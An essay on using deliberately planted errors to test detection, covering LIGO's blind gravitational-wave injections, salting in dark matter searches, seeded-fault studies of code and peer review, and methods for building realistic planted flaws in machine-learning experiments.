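In a four-month exercise in 2007, the team injected two signals. One was a short burst, later called the Equinox event because it arrived around the autumn equinox. According to *All-sky search for gravitational-wave bursts in the first joint LIGO-GEO-Virgo run* (2010), one search program flagged it, and the analysts found nothing wrong with the instruments or their surroundings. They estimated that noise would produce a similar event about once in 43 years. But they had run several searches, which together amounted to 5.1 years of data, so there was about a 10% chance that noise would produce such an event in at least one of them.

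The analysts thought 10% was too high and neither confirmed nor ruled out a gravitational wave. The sociologist Harry Collins writes in *Harry Collins's Gravitational Wave Project* that the argument lasted 18 months. An organiser who counted this as a miss would punish good judgement, because the signal was too weak to justify claiming a discovery.

The other signal imitated two dense stars spiralling into each other. Abadie, Abbott and colleagues (2010) explain in *Search for Gravitational Waves from Compact Binary Coalescence in LIGO and Virgo* that earthquakes near Sumatra were shaking the ground at LIGO's Louisiana site when the signal was injected. A rule for excluding unreliable data removed that period, and the signal with it. The analysts had planned to search the excluded periods for loud events too, but they learned the details of the injections before they did so.

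They investigated anyway and concluded that they would probably have pursued the signal and dismissed the earthquakes as its cause. That conclusion is weak evidence, because the early disclosure had already told them the answer, so their second look was no longer a valid test.

### The Big Dog of 2010

On 16 September 2010, an automatic alert woke Kanner at 2:40 a.m. The signal rose in pitch, as physicists expected from two black holes or neutron stars about to merge. Nine people in the United States and Italy discussed it by phone for about half an hour, then asked partner observatories to look for a flash of light from the same part of the sky. The signal seemed to come from the constellation Canis Major, so they nicknamed it the Big Dog.

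The analysts then had to work out how often noise could imitate such a signal. *Search for Gravitational Waves from Low Mass Compact Binary Coalescence* (2011) describes their method. A real wave reaches both LIGO sites within about a hundredth of a second, so if analysts shift one site's data by five seconds or more, any signals that still line up do so by chance. They shifted four months of data by every possible multiple of five seconds, which gave them the equivalent of 200,000 years of noise.

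Five chance coincidences were at least as strong as the Big Dog, a rate of about one every 40,000 years. The analysts had effectively searched in six ways, so they adjusted the rate to about one every 7,000 years. The chance of such a false alarm during the search was about 0.007%. However, a more general search for bursts did not report the signal. Its estimated false alarm rate was about one every three years, much too frequent to meet the threshold of one every eight years (Hayama, 2011).

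The collaboration treated the signal as a possible discovery for the next six months. Its members checked the instruments, wrote a paper and argued over whether the title should claim a "detection" or only "evidence". A separate committee reviewed the work. On 14 March 2011, about 300 people met in California, with another 100 online, and voted unanimously that the work was good enough to announce a first detection. Then the director of the LIGO Laboratory opened the envelope and told them the signal had been planted.

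This took 179 days, calculated from the dates in the LIGO Scientific Collaboration's *“Blind injection” stress-tests LIGO and Virgo's search for gravitational waves*. The hours of work are harder to estimate. If 100 people had each spent a fifth of their time on it, the exercise would have taken about ten person-years. Katsavounidis acknowledges that these drills took up significant time and delayed publications.

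When the envelope was opened, the analysts seemed to have made two mistakes. They had favoured a pair of black holes, but the injection team had meant to imitate a black hole and a neutron star. The analysts had also placed the source in Canis Major, far from its intended position. Within hours, the collaboration traced both discrepancies to the injection team's software. It had used an outdated model of the signal, and a sign error had inverted the signal in one detector. Once the analysts allowed for these errors, their methods gave the right answers.

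The same thing could happen in any drill. An organiser with a faulty answer key will blame reviewers for the organiser's own mistakes, so somebody else should check each planted error beforehand.

### Did the exercise help?

O'Shaughnessy, who helped lead the review of the work on estimating a signal's properties, says in *Big Dig* that the 2010 exercise gave the collaboration its first realistic test of the programs used for it. The exercise also made hundreds of scientists agree on how much evidence they needed before claiming a discovery. Kanner and Weinstein think that not knowing whether the signal was real also reduced bias, because people who doubted the detectors could find anything had to consider that it might be real, and those hoping for a Nobel Prize had to consider that it might be fake.

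On 14 September 2015, LIGO's upgraded detectors recorded a strong, real signal from two merging black holes. The analysts reused the 2010 checklist and adapted the arrangements for the review committee. Kanner and Weinstein remember the first days as surprisingly calm, and LIGO published the discovery 150 days after the signal arrived. Their account is good evidence that the preparations were useful, but the signal was very clear, and nobody knows how the collaboration would have coped without the drill.

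The exercises are much less useful for measuring how often LIGO finds signals. The collaboration was ready to announce only one of these three signals, a result compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 91%. LIGO measures this with software injections, which are simulated signals that analysts openly add to copies of the data. The burst search that found the Equinox event used one about every 100 seconds. Software injections show what the search programs can detect, while a blind injection also tests what people do with a detection.

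### Why LIGO stopped

*Validating gravitational-wave detections* (Biwer, Barker and colleagues, 2016) reports that LIGO made no blind injections in the first observing run of its upgraded detectors and had no plans for more. *SiGMa-Net II* (2026) reports three real signals in that run, eight in the second, 79 in the third and 128 in the first part of the fourth. LIGO stopped while real signals were still rare, so having plenty of them was not the reason, although the increase since then has made it harder to justify starting again.

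A more likely reason is that the exercise was mainly meant to prepare for a first discovery, which LIGO had now made. Real signals then gave analysts regular practice without the effort of running a secret exercise.

Blind injections also made people doubt real signals. In 2015, a member of the 2010 injection team told colleagues that nobody had injected the new signal, but some didn't believe him. They checked the channel that would have recorded an injection, then dozens of others in case a disgruntled colleague had faked the signal. If the signal had arrived a few days later, after the observing run officially began, he might have been sworn to secrecy. *Searching for Gravitational Waves with LIGO* (Weinstein, 2017) also describes the temptation to assume that a candidate is "probably a blind injection" and go back to bed. Katsavounidis similarly says that the possibility of an injection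 can make analysts less attentive and less willing to search.

LIGO still moves its mirrors to create false signals, but it now tells the analysts. Biwer and colleagues used such signals to test the analysis and to check that the detectors' measurements had the correct sign, since a sign error had caused confusion in 2010. In its third observing run, LIGO created false signals that imitated the continuous waves from spinning neutron stars. Tau and Whelan (2025) used these signals to check a search method in *Investigating Hardware Injections in LIGO O3 Data*.

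### Salting the data to prevent bias

Physicists who look for dark matter can also plant false signals to guard against bias in their analysis. Dark matter appears to make up about 85% of the matter in the universe, but nobody has detected it directly. LUX and its larger successor, LUX-ZEPLIN (LZ), looked for rare collisions between dark matter particles and atoms in tanks of liquid xenon. Radioactivity and instrument faults can produce similar events, so analysts write rules, called cuts, to discard them. If they can see that one cut leaves three promising events and another leaves none, they may favour the cut that gives the result they want.

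One remedy is to hide the promising events until the rules are final. This is simple but can also hide faults in the detector. Another remedy, called salting, is to mix fake events into the data. Analysts can then examine all the data, but they don't know which promising events are real, so they can't deliberately choose a rule that keeps or removes a real one.

*Sub-GeV Dark Matter Searches and Electric Field Studies* (2019) describes how LUX did this. Staff imitated dark matter collisions by combining pulses from tritium calibration data that the analysts hadn't seen. They added about 100 of these fake events to the data, each with a random identification number like those of real events. A restricted database recorded which events were fake. When the analysis was complete, the person in charge of the database revealed which of the remaining events were fake, and LUX removed them.

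Another search, CDMSlite, replaced 393 of its real events with artificial ones. The analysts knew the procedure but not the number. After they applied their rules, 105 fakes remained alongside 401 real events, according to *Search for Low-Mass Dark Matter with CDMSlite Using a Profile Likelihood Fit* (2018). Nobody had asked the analysts to pick out the fakes, so 105 out of 393 (27%) is not their hit rate.

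Because of this difference in purpose, a drill that measures detection has to count how many planted errors people find, while salt only needs to be indistinguishable from a real signal and plentiful enough to hide the true result. The CDMSlite team estimated how many events the largest real signal it couldn't rule out would produce, and aimed to have one to three times that many fakes left at the end. Making convincing fakes is the main difficulty, according to *Recommended conventions for reporting results from direct dark matter searches* (2021).

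Salting also can't prevent every late decision. After LUX removed its fake events, its analysts found two more kinds of bad event and wrote new rules to exclude them. *Results from a search for dark matter in the complete LUX exposure* (2016) explains that they tuned these rules only on calibration data, and that the excluded events clearly hadn't come from collisions in the xenon. This justification seems reasonable, but a less careful team could use it to remove inconvenient results.

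LIGO had a similar dispute in 2003, Weinstein recalls. A search with strict rules fixed in advance produced one candidate, which turned out to be the noise of a lost propeller plane flying low over one of the sites. Some analysts wanted to keep it in the calculations because it had met the rules, but the people who built the instruments thought that was absurd.

LZ has also used salting. In September 2026, it announced a single event that was very hard to explain by known background signals, although the evidence was too weak to claim a discovery (Brown University, *LZ experiment sees surprising result in search for dark matter*, 2026). The detector had recorded the event on 16 June 2023 (telescoper, *Has LZ seen a WIMP?*, 2026). When a result depends on one event, physicists have to be certain that no colleague planted it, even more than three years later.

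### What a laboratory can borrow

The record of planted errors needs to be secret during the drill and permanent afterwards. Before the drill starts, the organiser should add instructions for removing each error, then lock the record against changes. *Open data from the first and second observing runs of Advanced LIGO* (2019) stresses that a record of injections keeps them from being mistaken for real events. LIGO's public data archive, GWOSC, still lists the times of the 2010 blind injections and tests in *S6 Compact Binary Coalescence Hardware Injections* so that later researchers can exclude them.

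Three to five people ran LIGO's drills. A laboratory might need only two, one to plant the errors and another to check them. At least one should be allowed to reveal the planted errors if a colleague needs to know whether a surprising result is real. Neither should review the affected work, because they know which errors were planted.

Reviewers should record their conclusions before the organiser's fixed date for revealing the errors. The 2007 exercise shows the risk of revealing the answers before the work is finished, but the argument over the Equinox event lasted a year and a half. Katsavounidis recommends keeping the exercise short and giving a prompt answer, even if the findings are less complete. If the reviewers haven't finished by the deadline, the organiser can at least record how far they got.

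A laboratory could also leave a planted error in place from the raw data through to a draft paper. If the first reviewer misses it, the laboratory can see whether anyone catches it while discussing the result, repeating the experiment or writing the conclusions. But the drill has to end before the laboratory releases the paper. LIGO revealed that its signal was fake before submitting anything, although outside telescopes had already spent time looking for the source. Other scientists can start building on a published result quickly. Within a month of LZ's announcement, *A Vector-Like Lepton Interpretation* (Elahi and Schwaller, 2026) had proposed a dark matter particle that could explain LZ's one unusual event.

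## What code inspectors and peer reviewers find when errors are planted

LIGO's analysts had to find a signal and decide whether to believe it. People who review code or scientific papers have to search a long text for mistakes that could be anywhere and take almost any form, which is much closer to checking a machine-learning experiment. Researchers have studied both code review and peer review by listing a document's errors in advance, giving the document to many reviewers, and counting how many of the errors each one reported.

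### Programmers who found half the faults

*Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies* (Basili and Selby, 1985) reports tests of 74 people between 1982 and 1984. Thirty-two were professional programmers at NASA and one of its contractors, with an average of ten years' experience, and 42 were students at the University of Maryland. The participants worked on four short programs containing 34 faults in all, about one for every 25 lines. Most of the faults were natural. For one program, the researchers had recorded the mistakes made during its writing, and they put those mistakes back. They also planted other faults to make the range more typical.

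Each person checked three programs, using a different method on each. In code reading, they worked out what each part of the program did and compared that with the specification, without running it. In functional testing, they ran the program on inputs chosen from the specification. In structural testing, they chose inputs to make every statement run at least once.

On average, people found 50% of the faults in a program. The professionals did too, but they believed they had found 75%, the kind of overconfidence Weinberg hoped bebugging would cure. When the professionals read code, they found 16 percentage points more of the faults than they did on average with the other two methods, although they mostly used functional testing at work and thought it the most effective. In one group of students, code reading and functional testing did equally well, and in the other group all three methods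 did.

When people ran the programs, their tests made about 68% of the faults visible in the output, but they reported only 70% of those and missed the rest. The Berlin students who checked a reading without noticing it was wrong made a similar mistake.

Scores on a single program ranged from 0% to 100%, and years of experience correlated only weakly (0.22) with the number of faults people found. Professionals found about 75% of the faults in the easiest program and 28% in the hardest, and differences between programs account for nearly half the variation in their scores. Luck could account for up to another third, because each program had only seven to 12 faults. An organiser who gives each reviewer a different experiment to check could therefore easily mistake a hard experiment for a weak reviewer.

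Some misses may also have been deliberate. People reported a spelling mistake in an error message only about 11% of the time, compared with about 65% for errors in calculations. They may well have seen the spelling mistake and thought it too trivial to mention.

### Giving each reviewer a procedure

Reviewers who miss half the faults when they search for everything might do better by searching for one kind at a time. Porter, Votta and Basili (1995), in *Comparing detection methods for software requirements inspections*, tested this with 48 graduate students in teams of three. The students checked two documents that set out what software should do. One, for a system that monitors water levels, had 42 known faults in 24 pages. The other, for a car's cruise control, had 26 in 31 pages. The researchers had listed these faults beforehand but hadn't planted them.

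Some reviewers received only a description of the kinds of fault to look for, and others also received a checklist of questions. A third group used "scenarios", step-by-step procedures for finding one class of fault. One member of the team might check that the document described every piece of data consistently, while another looked for missing functions. Everyone read alone for up to two hours before the team met to agree on a list of faults.

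Teams with scenarios found 51% of the known faults, compared with 35% for the other teams. Porter and Votta, in *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*, repeated the experiment with 18 professional developers at Lucent Technologies, a telecommunications company. The professionals found 38% with scenarios and 21% without. They may have done worse than the students because most of each document was in a formal notation, and the students were taking a course in formal methods. Results also varied widely between teams, from 12% to 55% among professionals and 19% to 74% among students.

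Other researchers have struggled to reproduce the gain of 16 or 17 points. *A Replicated Experiment to Assess Requirements Inspection Techniques* (Lanubile and Visaggio, 1997) used the original team's materials and found no advantage for scenarios. *Assessing the Impact of Active Guidance for Defect Detection* (Lanubile and Calefato, 2004) compared scenarios with checklists that had a similarly narrow focus, and found that 43 graduate students did no better with the scenarios' step-by-step guidance. Because both groups had a narrow focus, the experiment couldn't test whether the focus itself helps. The original researchers also wrote the scenarios and compiled the list of faults, so they may have unintentionally fitted one to the other.

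Team meetings didn't help in any of the experiments. At Lucent, teams found 5.0% of the known faults for the first time in meetings, but they also left out 6.7% that a member had already found. Someone may have talked the finder out of reporting a fault, or the finder may have forgotten why it seemed wrong. Drill organisers should therefore collect each reviewer's findings before the team discusses them. Otherwise, a planted error that one reviewer caught and the others dismissed will look like one that nobody noticed.

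Reading order can also affect which defects reviewers find. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) describes an experiment in which some reviewers read a program's automated tests before the program. They found more defects in the tests than the other reviewers did, and the same proportion of defects in the program.

### Telling reviewers what to look for

A one-line instruction can have a larger effect than any of these procedures. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) asked 150 people, most of them working software engineers, to review 160 lines of code that registered users for a website. The researchers had planted two security flaws. The program wrote the user's unencrypted password to a log file if the database reported an error, and it protected stored passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break quickly. Two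 security engineers had found both flaws in a trial run.

The researchers randomly gave some reviewers no special instructions and told the rest that they were interested in security. Some of those told about security also had to work through a checklist. One version had 22 questions and the other had seven, all relevant to the code.

| Instructions | Found the logged password | Found the use of MD5 |
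|---|---|---|
| **No mention of security** | 1 of 33 (3%) | 7 of 33 (21%) |
| **Look for security problems** | 19 of 41 (46%) | 25 of 41 (61%) |
| **The same, with 22 questions** | 16 of 35 (46%) | 20 of 35 (57%) |
| **The same, with seven questions** | 19 of 41 (46%) | 28 of 41 (68%) |

Reviewers found 12% of the flaws without the instruction and 54% with it, about four and a half times as many, which is a large effect for one instruction. Braz and colleagues write that instructed reviewers were eight times as likely to find a flaw, but that figure is an odds ratio. The checklists had no measurable additional effect, even though both versions contained questions that pointed to the planted flaws.

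Reviewers who weren't told to look for security problems and missed the logged password most often said they had been concentrating on other things, such as whether the code was easy to read. An instruction can correct that focus. But 16 of the 41 people who were told to look for security problems, and had no checklist, still missed the use of MD5. The most common reason they gave was that they didn't know enough, so they needed to learn more. The only uninstructed reviewer who noticed the logged password worked at a bank that sends its staff warning emails about such leaks. This is one person's account, but it suggests that regular reminders of particular errors can help people notice them in ordinary review.

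The experiment measured only whether people found the two planted flaws, so it can't show whether the instructed reviewers wrongly flagged more sound code or missed ordinary bugs because they were focusing on security. A narrow focus may be less of a problem in code review than in the visual-search experiments, where planting targets helped people find only targets of the same kind. *First Come First Served* (2022) describes an experiment in which reviewers saw a comment that pointed out one bug. The researchers expected them to look for similar bugs and overlook other kinds, but this didn't happen.

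Giving reviewers extra motivation seems to matter less than directing them. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) summarises an experiment in which 183 students each reviewed five pieces of code, some with a tool that turned reviewing into a game. The game had no effect on the quality of their reviews.

### Planted errors in medical papers

Medical journals have tested their reviewers with whole manuscripts. In 1998, Fiona Godlee and colleagues at the BMJ added eight weaknesses to a paper, and 221 reviewers found two of them on average. That year, William Baxt and colleagues sent an invented manuscript with ten major errors to reviewers for *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. The reviewers found about a third of the errors, and 68% of the reviewers failed to notice that the results didn't support the conclusions.

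In a larger test at the BMJ, Sara Schroter and colleagues planted nine major errors in each of three reports of randomised trials, which are experiments that assign patients to treatments by chance. According to *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials*, 607 reviewers took part. *Keep calm and carry on* reports that between 418 and 522 of them reviewed each paper and found an average of 2.6 to 3.0 major errors, which is about 30% of those planted.

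Reviewers may do no better with errors that weren't planted. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of real trials. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a reporting deficiency can be a missing detail rather than a flaw that ruins the study. But this result gives no sign that the planted errors were unfairly hard to find.

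Reviewers with a hit rate of 30% could still reject far more than 30% of bad papers. A reviewer who has found three serious flaws already has good reason to recommend rejection, and may not bother to look for a fourth. If she has a 30% chance of catching each error, independently of the others, she has a 96% chance of catching at least one out of nine, but only a 30% chance of catching a paper's sole serious error. A drill with many errors in each document therefore shows which kinds of error people report, but is a poor guide to how often a single fatal error would get through.

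Journal reviewers also tend to read the paper but not its code. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists assessed AI-written reviews of papers from Nature's family of journals. Several remarked that the AI reviewers had opened the code and found problems in it. One thought a human reviewer wouldn't have done so, although the bug, if real, meant that the paper's core data were wrong. Another checked the code and confirmed an AI reviewer's claim of data leakage. People who receive only a write-up can't catch such a bug however skilled they are, so an organiser should check that each planted error is visible in the material reviewers open.

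### Whether training and practice help

The BMJ experiment also tested whether training helps. Schroter and colleagues randomly assigned reviewers to a workshop, a self-teaching package, or no training. On the next paper, the trained reviewers found about three of the nine major errors and the untrained reviewers about two. Six months later, the researchers could no longer detect a benefit. The trained reviewers had also become more likely to recommend rejection. Since every test paper was badly flawed, the trial couldn't show whether training also made reviewers harsher on good papers.

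One extra error out of nine is a gain of about 11 percentage points, which would be useful if it lasted. The other trials are no more encouraging. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a 2016 meta-analysis, pooled four trials with 616 reviewers and found that training had no effect on the quality of their reports. The estimate was imprecise, results varied between trials, and all four had a high risk of bias because people dropped out. *Problems with Peer Review Shine a Light on Gaps in Scientific Training* likewise concludes that short courses have either failed or helped only briefly. It suggests longer programmes and using test manuscripts to measure how well reviewers identify problems.

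Training from earlier in a career doesn't seem to make much difference either. Callaham and Tercier (2007), in *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers*, followed 306 reviewers who wrote 2,856 reviews for one journal over four years. Academic rank, formal training in statistics or critical appraisal, and most other factors one might expect to matter didn't predict how highly editors rated a review. These ratings are only a rough measure of error detection, though, because an editor may rate a thorough, polite review highly even if it misses a fatal error.

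Some of these trials gave reviewers feedback, but it was very different from the feedback airport screeners get from threat image projection. In two comparisons at *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, reviewers received the editor's rating of their review. A reviewer can learn from a low rating that her review was weak, but not which error she missed or how she could have found it. *Why training and specialization is needed for peer review* cites evidence that reviewers get worse over time, so reviewing many papers is apparently not enough to keep the skill.

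The software experiments provide even less evidence on the effect of practice. Porter's teams inspected two documents each, and the students' hit rates differed by about three points between the first and second rounds. That difference could easily be chance, but the data can't rule out an improvement of ten points. The procedure also didn't include showing reviewers their missed faults between rounds. Basili and Selby's programmers worked on three programs over three sessions, but everyone in a group tested the same program on the same day, so a change in scores could have come from either the programmers or the difficulty of the program. Braz and colleagues revealed the planted flaws afterwards but didn't ask anyone to review more code.

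So neither body of work has tested what advocates of regular drills propose, which is to have people review work with planted errors, show them exactly what they missed, repeat this several times, and check months later whether they find new errors. If scores varied as much as in Basili and Selby's experiment, a trial would need only about 50 reviewers per group, each tested on one new program, to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement in scores from 50% to 65%. Until someone runs such a trial, the case for practice in code review has to rely on evidence from pilots and baggage screeners. An organiser who wants better detection soon would do better to tell reviewers which kinds of error matter most.

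### From test documents to real reviews

All these hit rates come from documents full of errors, where almost any reviewer who kept looking would find something. No reviewer had to stay alert through 50 sound programs before reaching a flawed one. Code reviewers would probably miss more errors in ordinary work, as the Boston radiologists did.

Most of the reviewers also knew they were in a study, which may have made them more careful. But they had less at stake than someone whose own product depends on the code, and many had little time. Of the 522 people who opened Braz and colleagues' experiment, 357 quit before the end, and those who finished may have been more patient than the average reviewer.

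Although these experiments relied heavily on students, they may still be a fair guide to which method works better. Porter and Votta's professionals had lower hit rates than the students, but scenarios helped both groups by about the same amount. The student results may not indicate how many errors a particular team will catch.

Program size is harder to allow for. The programs in these experiments had at most a few hundred lines, which one person could read in an afternoon. A machine-learning experiment may depend on thousands of lines and on data nobody has inspected. The 2021 literature review reports that reviewers do worse on larger and more complex changes. It also reports that defects are hard to spot when the evidence for them is spread across a program, and that people with greater working memory are better at finding them. Data leaks are often spread across a program in this way,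 because the file that splits the data and the file that trains the model can each look correct.

AI reviewers have begun to catch the simpler bugs. In *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), Claude found all five planted textbook bugs, such as a loop that ran one step too far, in every run. When finding the bugs required knowledge of the code's subject matter, detection ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the bug and the model. On one function, all five AI reviews questioned a harmless-looking assumption about sorting and then declared the code correct, although it used the wrong method of interpolation. If a laboratory runs an AI review first, its human reviewers will mostly see the bugs that the AI missed, so a drill built from textbook bugs would test them on errors they rarely encounter.

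## Making planted errors that resemble real ones

A drill measures how well reviewers find planted errors. The result applies to natural errors only if the planted ones are representative of them in kind and difficulty. Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of data leaks but only 30% of badly chosen metrics. If the organiser plants equal numbers of each, she scores 55%. But if nine in ten of her laboratory's natural errors are badly chosen metrics and the rest are data leaks, she catches only 35% of them.

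Planted errors can also give themselves away, as the threats at odd angles did in airport images.

### Four sources of planted errors

| Source | Main cost | How the error can give itself away |
|---|---|---|
| **Written by hand** | An expert's time for every error | The writer repeats favourite tricks |
| **Small automatic change to code** | Cheap to make, but someone must discard changes that crash the program or do nothing | The code contradicts the comments and names around it |
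| **Real past error, put back** | Recovering the old code and separating the error from other changes | Reviewers remember it, or find the fix in the project's history |
| **Written by a language model** | Cheap to make, but an expert must check each one | The model adds a comment or changes the style of the code |

People who write errors by hand can imitate any kind they like, but they may misjudge how hard an error is to find. Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005), in *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?*, ran automated tests on eight programs. One, from the European Space Agency, contained 38 real faults. The other seven contained about 130 faults that ten people had written to be as realistic as possible. The researchers also created thousands of faults by making small automatic changes to all eight programs. In the Space Agency's program, the tests caught 77% of the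 real faults and 75% of the automatic ones. In the other seven, the average detection rate was 22 percentage points lower for the handwritten faults than for the automatic ones.

Andrews and colleagues concluded that the handwritten faults were harder to detect than real ones. But only one program had real faults, and the people who compiled the handwritten faults had discarded 38% of their original set as too easy and 18% as too hard. So the result shows how an organiser who throws out the "obvious" seeds can make a drill much harder than real work, but it doesn't show that handwritten errors are always too difficult.

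The automatic changes come from mutation testing, a method developers use to check whether their tests would detect a fault. A tool replaces a plus sign with a minus, reverses a condition or deletes a statement, and each altered program is called a mutant. *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) compared 230,000 mutants with 357 real faults from five large Java programs. For 73% of the real faults, a test that exposed the fault also exposed at least one mutant that the other tests had missed. For 63 of the faults, the researchers found no obvious automatic change that would produce something similar. Others would need cleverer tools than the usual ones, such as a fault where the program looked for the first dot in a name instead of the last.

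Both studies measured what automated tests detect, which may differ from what people detect. A test checks a program's output, while a reviewer mostly reads the code. A reversed condition might pass every test but look clearly wrong to anyone who reads the line. The studies are therefore good evidence that mutants can stand in for many real faults for assessing tests, but weak evidence that they can for assessing reviewers.

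### Putting real errors back

A real past error is realistic by definition, at least in the place where it first occurred. Basili and Selby used real past errors in one of their programs. Just and colleagues did so on a larger scale by finding the change that had fixed each fault and reversing it. Of 1,179 apparent fixes, they kept 357 (30%), after discarding those whose old code wouldn't compile, those whose fault they couldn't reproduce, and those they couldn't separate from unrelated changes.

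Machine-learning faults seem even harder to recover from public records. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski, 2025) cites earlier work in which researchers could reproduce only about 3% of the faults reported on two popular websites for programmers. Another group could reproduce only 52% of the faults even in curated collections. A laboratory can reproduce a much larger share of its own errors if it saves the code, data and settings as soon as somebody finds one.

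One fix can also repair several errors. *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* (2024) lists several fault types for a single bug when the fix changed several parts of the model. An organiser who reverses such a fix plants all of those errors and has to decide beforehand whether finding one counts as a hit.

### Asking a language model for a bug

For *Tricky²*, Granger, Khati and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5 and a smaller OpenAI model to add bugs to programs from coding competitions. In each request, they told the model to add exactly one bug from a list of types, leave any existing bugs alone, and avoid adding comments or changing the formatting. The model also had to report the bug's type and position, which gives an organiser a draft answer key. This produced 8,808 altered programs.

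The only automatic check Granger and colleagues made was that the programs had no syntax or compilation errors, so some of the "bugs" may be harmless, and a reviewer who passed one of those would be right. They also say that errors models make by accident would be more realistic but are hard to collect in large numbers. A model's deliberate bug may well be a textbook one, whereas an accidental error comes from something the model misunderstood.

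### Do artificial faults damage a model in the same way?

A machine learning experiment can be wrong even when every line of code is correct, because the fault can be in the data or the settings. Ahmed and colleagues tested how well artificial faults of this kind imitate 86 real ones. One tool, DeepCrime, offered 24 kinds of change to make before training, such as mislabelling part of the data, lowering the learning rate (how far the model adjusts at each step) or removing examples from rare classes. Another tool altered trained models, for instance by shuffling some of their weights.

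The researchers trained each model five times, because training involves chance. For every test input, they calculated the share of the five copies in which a fault turned a correct answer into a wrong one. If *a* is that share for the artificial fault and *r* is the share for the real fault, their two measures are as follows, with each sum taken over all the test inputs:

- coupling strength = sum of min(*a*, *r*) ÷ sum of *a*
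- behavioural similarity = sum of min(*a*, *r*) ÷ sum of max(*a*, *r*)

For example, suppose the artificial fault always makes a model misclassify 10 images and the real fault always makes it misclassify 40, with six images in common. The coupling strength is 6/10, or 0.6, but the similarity is only 6/44, or 0.14.

The actual results were similar. Most changes made before training had a median coupling strength between 0.5 and 0.6, but their median similarity was only about 0.15 to 0.25. So an artificial fault tends to cause some of the same mistakes as a real one, but not most of them. The resemblance was weaker for faults in the data than for faults in the code.

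Changes made to the model after training resembled real faults even less. They were 61 times faster to make in one comparison and about 150 times faster in another, because they require no retraining. But they are of little use in a drill, since the code and data the reviewer reads would contain no error. Retraining is slow for researchers who need thousands of mutants, but the organiser of a drill may need only a few dozen planted errors.

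### A catalogue of machine-learning flaws

*Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems* (Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues, 2019) has the most useful list of coding and data errors. The researchers studied 1,059 problem reports and code changes from public websites, interviewed 20 researchers and developers, and sorted the faults they found into 92 types. Tools at the time could automatically introduce only six of these types, although DeepCrime has since added more.

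On the websites, the most common fault was data of the wrong shape, which often stops a program from running, but people in interviews talked more about missing preprocessing, too little training data and wrong labels. In a survey of 21 other people, 95% had encountered problems with training data. Most of those who rated these problems called them critical and said they took a lot of effort to find and fix.

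A fault that crashes the program makes a poor planted error, because the crash reveals it before the reviewer can find it. A better planted error would resemble one that an interviewee described, in which a program loaded data with its dimensions in the wrong order. The program still ran, and the interviewee never understood how.

That list predates AI systems that run whole experiments, and it covers faults in building a model better than faults in reasoning about a result. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026), a collection of deliberately flawed experiment proposals, has categories that fill much of this gap. The table combines ideas from both lists with invented examples that an organiser could adapt.

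| Flaw | Example of a seed | Where a reviewer could find it |
|---|---|---|
| **Test data leak into training** | The code uses the average of all the data to rescale them, and only then sets aside the test set | The order of the two steps |
| **Wrong baseline** | The new method gets 50 rounds of tuning, while the method it has to beat keeps its default settings | The tuning logs |
| **Metric doesn't match the claim** | The report claims that a model is more honest, but the script counts how often it declines to answer | The definition of the score |
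| **Silent data filter** | The script drops answers it can't read, and the new method produces more of these | The number of answers scored |
| **Silent change of random seed** | The number that controls how the data are split changes for one method only, so the two methods face different test questions | The two settings files |
| **Confounded comparison** | The new method also runs on a larger model | The model names |
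| **Blocked mechanism** | A test of long-term memory uses conversations short enough for the model to read all at once | The length of the conversations |
| **Circular evaluation** | The AI model that selected the training examples also grades the answers | The name of the grader |
| **Unmet theoretical condition** | A guarantee requires independent samples, but the code draws overlapping ones | The sampling code |
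| **Wrong preprocessing** | The code scales brightness from 0 to 1 in training images but from 0 to 255 in test images | A summary of the input values |
| **Wrong labels** | The code sorts the files by name but leaves their labels in the old order | A handful of labelled examples |

Filling in the last column confirms that reviewers could have seen the error, and gives the scorer something definite to compare with their reports.

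The list doesn't show how many seeds of each kind to plant. In *Tampered ML*, confounded comparisons make up 20.5% of the flaws and data leaks only 2.8%, but an AI model chose those flaws. Ebadian and colleagues say nobody knows how common such flaws are in real research. A laboratory's own record of past errors is a better guide, even if it is short.

### How *Tampered ML* plants a flaw

Ebadian and colleagues built their collection to test whether AI models can tell a sound experiment from a flawed one. It contains 1,858 pairs of proposals from 981 papers that major machine-learning conferences selected for special presentation. AI models, mostly Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, carried out the following steps.

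1. A model chooses an important experiment from a paper and extracts the facts about it, including the data, procedure, tuning, metrics and controls. If the paper leaves something out, the model marks it as unspecified instead of guessing.
2. Several checkers compare the facts with the paper and vote on whether they are faithful. A model then turns the facts into a proposal, and the checkers vote again. A version that fails gets one repair, and the pipeline discards it if it fails again. Another check makes sure that the proposal makes sense on its own.
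3. A model plans a single flaw, using the list of facts rather than the finished text. This helps to make the flaw a change of method instead of a change of wording.
4. The model edits the proposal to introduce that flaw and changes as little else as possible. A typical proposal has about 1,050 words, and the median edit changes 2.0% of the text, or roughly 20 words.
5. The pair then has to pass four gates. The edited detail must really differ from the paper, and must not accidentally match another version of the experiment in it. The two proposals must describe different experiments, so that no one could follow both at once. The flaw must be detectable without reading the paper. And nothing in the wording may reveal which version is the altered one.
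6. Finally, the researchers removed pairs that a group of AI models found easy.

A laboratory could copy most of this for its own experiments. Step 3 is especially useful, because an organiser who starts by looking for a line to change tends to plant whatever is easy to type. But *Tampered ML* alters only a written plan. An organiser who changes the code of a finished experiment also has to rerun it, or the saved results won't match the code and a reviewer could find the planted error from the mismatch alone.

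The last step, removing the errors that AI models catch, makes sense for a drill if the laboratory runs an AI review before the human one. Otherwise it makes the planted errors harder to detect than natural ones, much as discarding the easy handwritten faults did.

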